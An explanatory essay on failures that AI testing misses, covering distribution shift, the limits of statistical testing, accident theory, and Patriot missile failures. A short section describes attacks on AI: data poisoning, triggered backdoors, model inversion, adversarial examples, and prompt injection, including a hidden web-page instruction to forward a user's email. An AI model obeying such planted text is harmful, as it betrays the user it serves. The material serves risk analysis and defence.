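# Unknown Unknowns in AI Deployment: Failures That Testing Misses Under Attack and in New Conditions

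## What testing can show about an AI system

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means running it on chosen cases and counting how often it gets them right. Developers, regulators and armed forces rely on that count to decide whether to deploy the system. The count covers only the cases in the test. How well it predicts performance in a clinic or on a battlefield depends on how closely conditions there resemble the test, and on whether anyone there is trying to make the system fail. An unknown unknown is a way of failing that the people responsible for a system have not thought of, and so have not tested for or guarded against.

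For example, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (newer models have since replaced all three). Working alone from the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to play the patient, and let most of them consult one of the same models. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

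The models' medical knowledge was much the same in both settings, and the problems arose in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but many users then left it out of their answer. Two common checks would not have warned a developer. Scores on exam questions about the same topics bore little relation to the results with people, and simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than real people. Changing only the users, one part of the context of use (the task, surroundings, inputs, users and opponents), was enough to cause these failures.

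### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made the term "unknown unknowns" famous at a Pentagon briefing on 12 February 2002, when a journalist asked him about the lack of evidence linking Iraq to terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. He distinguished known knowns (things we know we know) from known unknowns (gaps we are aware of) and unknown unknowns (gaps we do not know we have). In his memoir, *Known and Unknown* (2011), he gave an example of each: gravity, the extent of Iran's nuclear programme, and the hijackings of 11 September 2001.

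For a camera system that recognises vehicles, the error rate on clear daylight pictures might be a known known. Fog is a known unknown if everybody realises it could spoil the pictures but nobody has measured by how much, and testers can find out by trying the system in fog. They cannot plan a trial for an unknown unknown because they have not thought of the problem.

Engineers had been using the distinction for more than thirty years before Rumsfeld's briefing. *Adapting to Flexible Response* (OSD Historical Office, 2013), the Pentagon's official acquisition history, describes a 1968 industry study in which Hudson Drake of the aircraft maker North American Rockwell wrote of "unanticipated unknowns". Drake argued that a contractor could estimate the cost of the problems he was aware of quite precisely, but could not estimate the cost of the others at all. The history gives the example of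 the C-5A transport aircraft, whose builders had to develop beryllium brakes after standard materials proved inadequate. In the same year, Lieutenant General William Bunker used the terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" when discussing complex weapons. In December 1971 Gilbert Fitzhugh, who had chaired a presidential panel on defence, used the nickname "unk-unks" for unknown unknowns in testimony to a Senate committee, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021).

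Donald Rumsfeld first heard a variant of the phrase "unknown unknowns" in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both served on a commission on ballistic missile threats. Its members were concerned that some intelligence briefers who had no information about an activity inferred that it had not happened. Someone reading a clean test report can make the same mistake by concluding that the system has no failures because the tests found none.

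### From written rules to trained models

The mistake is easier to make with AI because of how developers build it. In a program written rule by rule, an engineer states what the system should do in each condition. For example, the route planner for a fighter jet might contain the rule "stay 50 km away from any missile launcher". A reviewer can find that rule, ask where the number came from, and change it when the enemy buys a longer-range missile. The engineer may still have forgotten something, but colleagues can at least read the rules she wrote.

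A trained model has no such line. Developers give it many examples or run it in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs score well. If every missile in the simulator flew 50 km, the model may come to depend on that range even though nobody decided that it should. The dependence is spread through the internal numbers, so a reviewer cannot simply look it up.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), a paper led from a US Navy laboratory, describes a simulated mission in which an AI agent controls a jet that must destroy an ammunition store while evading two missile launchers. The agent succeeds as long as the missiles' range stays constant. When the range grows, the launchers shoot the jet down. The agent does not detect the change and keeps sending aircraft, which are also shot down. The scenario is an illustration,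 not a trial of a fielded weapon, but it shows how a good record can depend on a condition that nobody wrote down.

Testing uses a system's behavior under one set of conditions, P, to infer its behavior under the conditions of later use, Q. If the system fails on k of n test cases drawn from P, then k/n estimates its failure rate under P. Applying that figure to the system in use assumes that Q is close enough to P. The test cannot check this assumption, because every case in it came from P. Adding more cases from P makes the estimate for P more precise but gives no information about Q. Even under P, a very rare failure may not appear in any practical number of trials.

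A gap between P and Q is called distribution shift. It means that the data a system meets in use differ from the data on which developers trained and tested it. A change in weather can cause it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of advice to the US Air Force, points out that a model with no training data from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them. Dirt building up on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software can also cause a shift.

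Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina reached 90% accuracy in the laboratory but could not read many of the images taken in Thai clinics, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. It was trained on high-resolution images, whereas nurses in the clinics often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly and in poor light. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) learned about such conditions by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven sites for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The technique can also work outside the laboratory. In a trial within a Thai national screening programme, reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a system reached 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. The analysis included 7,651 patients, and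 specialists re-read every image as a safeguard.

The National Academies warn that AI models in general cannot reliably detect when an input lies outside what they learned from, so a wrong answer may look like any other. They also warn that changes to an input too small for a person to notice can cause a wrong answer. An input designed to make a trained model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a stop sign so that a classifier labelled it a speed limit sign.

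### How armed forces test

Test and evaluation (T&E) is the military process of gathering and judging evidence on whether a system is fit for service. For an AI system, it might begin with developers measuring accuracy on images they kept out of training, then move to trials in realistic conditions. A Pentagon memorandum of December 1966, which the OSD Historical Office quotes, shows why those later trials matter, even for hardware without AI. Some problems appeared only after a system entered service. After spending about $2 billion to develop and produce three types of ship-to-air missile, the department had to spend another $350 million correcting faults in those it had already installed.

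A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an opponent does. For instance, it might try camouflage patterns on vehicles until a classifier misses one. When the red team finds a way the system can fail, it turns an unknown unknown into a known unknown, which T&E then measures.

The evidence is then used to define an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the responsible authority approves a system for use. An authority might approve the vehicle classifier for daylight and temperatures above freezing, because its training images contain no frost. An envelope is a good defence against conditions that somebody has thought to name, but it gives no protection against others.

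### Where an opponent can act

Weather does not study a system before spoiling its pictures. An opponent can, and will then choose the cases on which it fails, so that a failure rate averaged over ordinary cases is a poor guide to what happens under attack. Counter-AI is anything an opponent does to deceive, degrade or disable an AI system, such as setting out a decoy that a classifier takes for a real launcher. (A former CIA official, writing in The Cipher Brief in 2025, stretches the term to cover defence against such acts as well.)

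Long before a system is deployed, an attacker can plant material in its training data to change how the model later behaves, which is called data poisoning. The Cipher Brief describes a hypothetical insider at a bank who tampers with old lending records, so that months later a loan system turns down qualified applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A backdoor is harder to catch, because the model behaves normally until the attacker presents a chosen trigger. The National Academies judge that testing against every possible trigger is intractable. If the system is retrained after deployment, the attacker has another chance to tamper with the training data.

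An adversary can attack a model through its supply chain, since military developers often build on open-source components to which the adversary may have contributed. An attacker who can only query the model may still be able to reconstruct some of its training data, such as the faces used to train a face recognition system. This is called a model inversion attack, and what the attacker learns from it can help in crafting adversarial examples.

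An opponent may not need access to a system to attack its inputs. They can paint a vehicle or put up a decoy to mislead the system through its own sensors. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in text that the model reads while doing its task. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line telling an assistant to forward its user's email.

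An AI component runs on ordinary computers and networks, which an enemy can attack by jamming a link, flooding a server with requests, or breaking in and changing files. The National Academies think these older kinds of attack may be an even larger risk than those peculiar to AI. They use the term "AI corruption" for accidents as well as attacks, because heavy rain and a hostile act can both distort sensor data. An operator who sees only the wrong output may be unable to tell which caused it.

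In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with the help of a language model. The invitation did not disclose that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some of the questions. According to the title, the physicians became more accurate overall but also relied on the tool when they should not have. The experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker who could make a trusted tool wrong at a chosen moment would benefit from the same false reliance among its users.

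### Three senses of "could not be foreseen"

After a system fails, its owners often say that nobody could have foreseen the failure. That claim can mean three things, and each calls for a different remedy.

Sometimes somebody already knew about the failure, though the users did not. Browning observes in *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects* that inquiries into space shuttle disasters and train derailments commonly find that someone on the project knew the key fact but it never reached the people in charge. The magazine Aerospace America uses the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that exists in an organisation without anyone consciously recognising it. The Thai clinics are probably another case where somebody knew of the problem, since the nurses would have known without a study that the light was bad. Asking colleagues about such problems takes less effort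 than finding them through more testing.

In other cases, the failure could have been found, but nobody looked for it. Browning, a professor of operations management, believes that many and perhaps most of the unknown unknowns in projects could have been known in advance. He recommends independent reviews, long interviews and rewards for people who bring bad news. The failure in the chatbot study was of this kind. Developers are well able to test a model with real people, and Bean and colleagues want them to do so before any public release in healthcare.

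In the strictest sense, an unknown unknown is a failure that did not exist at the time of the test, because an opponent or a change in the world created it later. One reader of Browning's essay objected that true unknown unknowns cannot be known until change occurs, and another that large defence projects last long enough for the world to change around them. Browning replied that rapid change is already on his list of warning signs. That is a fair answer, but a tester who sees a warning sign knows only to expect surprises, not which ones.

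This strict meaning covers fewer failures than one might expect. A failure requires a weakness in the system and an event that exposes it, and the weakness is often already present during testing. In the missile scenario, the agent already depended on a constant range, even if the longer-range missile did not yet exist. Chadwick and colleagues call the assumption of a constant range "an obvious oversight" and propose drawing the range at random, around averages of 50, 55 and 60 km for tests of increasing difficulty. This makes the range a known unknown. Testers still cannot vary something they have not thought of, and the researchers do not claim that their catalogue of novelties, which has eight levels from new objects to new events, is complete. A failure is new in the strict sense only if testers had neither the event itself nor a close enough substitute for it.

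Hindsight makes it harder to judge whether a failure was foreseeable. One of Browning's readers warned that people tend to "predict the past", assuming that an event must have been foreseeable because it happened. Browning accepted the danger but maintained that in many cases somebody had known at the time. Evidence from before the failure can settle much of this disagreement. A memo or bug report shows that somebody knew, and a method already in use on similar systems shows that a search could have succeeded. If neither is found, there is little evidence that people should have foreseen the failure beyond the fact that it happened.

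## Why some failures cannot be found before use

More testing finds more failures, so it is natural to hope that enough testing would find them all. The argument against that hope draws on statistics, software engineering and computer security. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, and success on one input is weak evidence about similar ones.
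2. A sample of test cases supports conclusions only about conditions like those it came from.
3. An opponent looks for the inputs on which the system fails and ignores the typical ones.
4. Opponents and circumstances change after the test.
5. Therefore, a good test record does not set a limit on how often the system will fail in use.

Tests are still worth running even if some failures cannot be found before use. A system that fails a test will probably also fail in use, and testing can find common faults with little effort.

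### Too many inputs to try

Suppose a vehicle classifier's accuracy depends on 20 features of a scene, such as the light, the camera angle and the dust on the lens, and each feature has only five settings. That gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator that ran a thousand combinations per second would need about 3,000 years to test them all.

Engineers never test every case, but they can sometimes infer how a system will handle the untested ones, however many there are. If a bridge holds more weight than it will ever carry in use, they can infer that it will hold lighter loads. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this kind of inference seldom works for software. Programs fail on particular combinations of events, and there is usually no single quantity, like weight, that testers can increase to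 make every case harder. Adversarial examples show that trained models have the same problem.

Testers can draw inferences about untested scenarios only if they know how a system reaches its decisions, according to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Department of Defense. The study recommends building a model of what drives the system's decisions and then checking that model. It also reports that manufacturers' trade secrecy has already hidden the workings of several systems that testers could otherwise have understood.

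### What a clean record proves

Statistics gives a precise answer to how much a clean record is worth under good conditions. Suppose that testers run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

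If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%, so the test record would be compatible with about 1,000 failures if an armed force then used the system a million times. Testers would need three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

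The rule holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook. Flying a drone over the same field 3,000 times in one sunny week gives far fewer than 3,000 independent trials and doesn't test how the drone performs in snow.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that the rule of three is too pessimistic because it ignores what people knew before the test. In its example, doctors know that an old contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate and seems implausibly high. The paper instead starts from the belief that the new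 agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that it is less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients without a reaction, this approach gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

They are right that analysts should use what they know, but the lower figure depends on how similar the two agents are. Littlewood and Strigini looked for a similar shortcut in software and found no convincing measure of how alike two programs are, so they could not say how much an old program's good record should count for a new one. The problem is at least as hard for a trained model, since retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

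### An attacker needs only one failure

The failure rate p is an average. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and let P(x) be the probability that x appears in ordinary use. Then p is the sum of P(x)f(x) over all inputs. An input that almost never appears adds almost nothing to p, even if the system fails on it every time.

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them from P. If A is the set of inputs the attacker can produce, the failure rate under attack is the largest value of f(x) for x in A. This equals 1 if A contains even one failing input that the attacker can find. Computer scientists call averaging over P average-case analysis and taking the maximum over A worst-case analysis.

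Suppose that one in every million paint patterns makes a classifier mistake a tank for a lorry. Over 100 ordinary encounters, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 1 in 10,000. An opponent who discovers one of these patterns and paints it on 100 tanks may get 100 mistakes. The testers' estimate of one in a million was correct, but it did not predict how many mistakes would occur in the battle. The opponent violated both conditions behind the rule of three by repeating the same input.

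Finding the pattern may not be hard. Random guessing would take about a million tries, which someone with a stolen copy of the model could finish in about three hours at 100 tries a second. An attacker who can see the model's internal numbers can usually use them to guide the search and finish sooner.

Attackers face limits. Without a copy of the model or a close substitute, an attacker may have to experiment where the defender can see. A pattern that works on a computer may fail on a muddy tank seen from an odd angle. The defender may also notice the trick and repair the model, so the damage depends partly on how long the repair takes. Porter and colleagues therefore want testers to compare how fast an adversary can develop a new exploit with how fast the system's owners can counter it.

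Red teams use worst-case reasoning on the defender's behalf, and a long search that finds nothing gives some reassurance. But it can't give a rate such as 3/n, because there is no fixed population of attacks to sample at random. The result depends on the team's skill, how long it searched and which attack methods were known at the time.

Even an excellent search for failures goes out of date. Slayton (2020), in *The Promise and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a short history of military computing, observes that changing circumstances can make the models behind an intelligent machine irrelevant, so they need constant maintenance. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by an unlimited amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. An armed force that updates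 a model every week to keep up with its enemy never runs one version long enough to gain that confidence.

### Very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing has limits even when nobody is attacking the system. They were writing about ordinary software whose failure could kill many people. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion (10^9) hours. Even this strict requirement leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

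They asked what someone could conclude from a program that had run for t₀ hours without failing, if that person had no other information. They generously assumed that the test conditions matched real use. On their model, the probability that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, testers would first need to observe a billion clean hours, which would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years if they spread the test over 1,000 copies. Someone who started with good reasons for confidence would need less testing, but a 1,000-hour test can support a claim of a million hours only for someone who already more or less believed it.

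Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures appear early and those that remain rarely cause failures. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command-and-control system, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units of running time, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

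Very reliable software can still exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could have known the switches were this reliable before a great deal of use. One remedy they discuss is to avoid depending on such high reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, however good it looked, which meant adding separate protection.

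Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but called it absurd to claim that the same numerical limits apply to all systems, which range from a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system to the networks that control air traffic. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, although doubts then shifted to whether the simulation was right.

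Many requirements for military AI are modest enough to test before use. If a commander needs a classifier to be right 95% of the time in known conditions, testers can check this with a few hundred well-chosen images. The 1993 result applies to failures that must almost never happen, such as firing on a friendly aircraft.

### Danzig and the loss of control

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, extended the concern from single programs to whole armed forces in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expects that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects and sabotage. Emergent effects come from the way parts interact and can occur even when no part is faulty. He concludes that the US security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

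Danzig bases this on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. He points out that deterrence discourages attacks but does not prevent accidents. New weapons also spread to other countries, whose safety standards may be lower, and each new owner increases the number of possible interactions. He does not think anyone can reliably estimate the resulting risk.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Danzig said that makers of driverless cars can test them on the public roads where they will work, but an armed force cannot rehearse what an enemy trying to surprise it will do. He also doubted that a human operator offers much protection, because the approval of an operator who sees the battle only through screens supplied by the same computers is not an independent check.

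Danzig's forecast is hard to score because it gives no rates or dates, and almost any long military programme will have some accidents. It is more useful as advice on spending. If some loss of control is coming, armed forces should design systems that fail less harmfully and recover quickly, and should agree with their rivals on how to report accidents. Danzig also wants more testing and more red teams, so he thinks some of these failures can be found.

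### Normal accidents and high reliability

Danzig's expectation resembles an older theory by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are nearly unavoidable in systems with complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads faster than anyone can stop it. Perrow thought these properties require contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, so that everyone responds at once, but complex interaction requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

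Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, give a fictional example of both properties. An American missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. Testers could have run each side's system alone for years without seeing this failure. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, apply Perrow's framework to AI more generally and note that systems already in use are highly complex and becoming more so.

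High-reliability theory grew out of research by Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, where dangerous work went on every day with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to how the organisations behaved. Leaders put safety first, crews trained constantly, important tasks had backups, and junior staff could stop an operation that looked wrong.

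The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of alarming near misses and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better. The record does not settle the dispute, because followers of Perrow can cite the near misses and followers of La Porte can reply that people caught every one before it led to an accidental nuclear war. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Ding thinks scholars of military accidents have been preoccupied with this dispute, and he looks instead at how armed forces develop and buy software.

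Much depends on whether organisations that use AI can learn quickly enough. An aircraft carrier's crew practises thousands of landings on a ship that changes slowly, and it sees at once when a landing goes wrong. People who use a classifier in war may get a new version every few months and may never find out which of its answers were wrong. High-reliability habits would still help them, but probably less than they help a carrier's crew.

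### Does the argument apply to every weapon?

A sceptic could say that none of this is special to AI. No army has tested a rifle in every condition, and enemies have always looked for weak points. Slayton describes Operation Igloo White, in which American forces scattered sensors through the jungle in the late 1960s and early 1970s to detect North Vietnamese trucks and troops. Some sensors picked up the sound of voices and engines, and others detected the ammonia in urine. The North Vietnamese could fool them with empty trucks and animals, which is one reason the operation became a very expensive failure. Porter and colleagues also say that AI does not change the essence of testing.

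The sceptic is right that all four premises apply to ordinary weapons to some extent, and the 1993 paper on software had nothing to do with machine learning. But the methods engineers use to cope with these problems in ordinary weapons work less well for AI. Engineers can make a part stronger than it needs to be, keep a design simple, or change it only a little at a time so that its past record remains partly relevant. A developer cannot make a neural network "stronger" in the same sense. A soldier also notices when a rifle jams, whereas a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses this danger. AI therefore differs from ordinary weapons in degree, and the size of the difference has to be judged from particular cases.

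### Failures of effort and imagination

Another objection builds on Browning's view that people could have discovered many unknown unknowns in advance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) concludes that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. It rejects the common view that these disasters were freak accidents in complex systems. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* likewise attributes major losses at least as much to social and organisational factors as to technical flaws.

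Failures in military AI can easily result from simple neglect. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked weapons programmes to report whether they involved AI. It received no replies, although it had itself counted several hundred that did. Disagreement over definitions and worries about budgets may explain some of the silence. Still, an organisation that does not know which of its systems contain AI cannot credibly blame their failures on the limits of testing.

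This objection is probably right about most past disasters, and it gives a good reason to look for ignored warnings first. But it does not refute the argument, for two reasons. The disasters that Kroll and colleagues list involved no opponent who studied the system and changed tactics, so they are poor evidence about failures in war. People can also know about a kind of failure without being able to find the instance that matters. Specialists know that some pattern of paint may fool an image classifier, which makes the general problem a known unknown, but a gunner still does not know which pattern the enemy will use next month.

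### What would count against the argument

The last objection is that a claim about unlisted failures cannot be refuted. If a system works for ten years, someone who believes the claim can still reply that the hidden failure has not happened yet. This objection is correct for any single system. No finite number of trials without a failure can rule out a failing input, so the claim that one exists should not by itself stop anyone from using a system.

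The argument can be tested if it is applied to many systems. Before each system enters service, its testers could list every failure mode they know of and state a 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate. Investigators would then record what happened in use. If the bounds were sound, no more than about one system in 20 should exceed its bound. A much higher share would support the argument. The argument would be much weaker if the systems stayed within their bounds in new conditions and against capable opponents, and if nearly all their failures were already on the lists.

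Evidence could also undermine individual premises of the argument. If testers could regularly use results from one environment to predict the failure rate in a very different one, they could conclude more from a sample than the argument allows. Littlewood and Strigini said in 1993 that nobody could do this for software. A mathematical proof that a system behaves correctly on every input in a stated range would make sampling that range unnecessary, although the proof would cover a formal description of the world and might omit something in the real one. If fresh red teams with new methods repeatedly failed to find anything that the first team had missed, it would be reasonable to think that the first team had found nearly everything within an attacker's reach.

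Investigators need to count the systems that worked, the hours they ran and the attacks they survived, as well as the failures, because any large collection of systems will have some failures. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that software engineers had missed the chance to keep such records over the previous 20 years. They could not even find out how often a property that someone had "proved" to be true of a program later turned out to be false.

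## Patriot missile batteries in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires guided missiles at them. In the versions used in the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer applied rules written by engineers to classify a target by its flight path and other characteristics. These versions did not use machine learning.

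Patriot is probably the best-documented case of an armed force using a weapon in a new context. Congressional auditors, a British board of inquiry and a Pentagon advisory committee all investigated its failures, and a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s published his own account. The US Army acquired the system to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, then used it against ballistic missiles in the desert, and later did so in skies full of friendly aircraft. None of them blamed the failures on an Iraqi trick, so the cases show what a change of context can do without a clever opponent.

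### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

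Patriot's designers expected targets flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 mph. They also expected crews to move often to avoid detection, so the system would run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5, or 3,750 mph. Alpha Battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object would be next. It then processed radar signals only from a region around the predicted position, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. An error in the time moved the gate, and a large enough error left the missile outside it.

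The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the software had to convert into seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100…, a fraction that repeats forever, as one third does in decimal. The computer's registers (its temporary storage for numbers) held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the fraction short. GAO's figures match a cut after 23 binary places:

stored value = 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.0999999046

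error per tick = 0.1 − 0.0999999046 ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

A hundred hours contain 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks. The total error was therefore 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
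| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. Either shift is far too large for the system to track a Scud. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said tracking failed once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours.

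The Army had the information it needed two weeks before the strike, when the project office received Israeli data on 11 February showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50% after 20 hours, but officials never did this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for so long. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

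The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the tape carrying it had arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February. The fix took about five days to write and another ten to deliver. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

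The error was discovered only because the Israelis recorded how their Patriots performed. American commanders had portable recorders too, but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Nobody had looked for this failure before the war. By the day of the strike somebody knew about it, but Alpha Battery's crew did not know that 20 hours was the limit. The rounding error existed before the long deployment exposed it, so testers could have found it by leaving a Patriot switched on for a few days. The Army ran an endurance test of this kind afterwards.

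### From the edge of space to crowded skies

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects.

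John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on early studies suggesting that Patriot's automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode in 1991. Hawley believes the Army became complacent after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In a 1992 paper, he warned against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

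In 2003 Patriot's main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack but not these conditions, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft.

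Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, testers would have needed roughly 61,500 independent friendly flights without a mistake to show that the rate was lower than this. The Defense Science Board argued that the roughly 60 Patriot units in the field may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody.

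### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the board of inquiry's findings, reports that the classification criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

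A working identification friend or foe (IFF) system would have prevented the shootdown. IFF equipment sends a signal to an aircraft, which automatically replies. The battery requested an encrypted reply (Mode 4) but received none. The board thought the most likely cause was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The battery could also have used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

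The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to identifying false alarms. The crew followed the rules of engagement, but the board believed that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board listed eight contributory factors, including a return route that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were.

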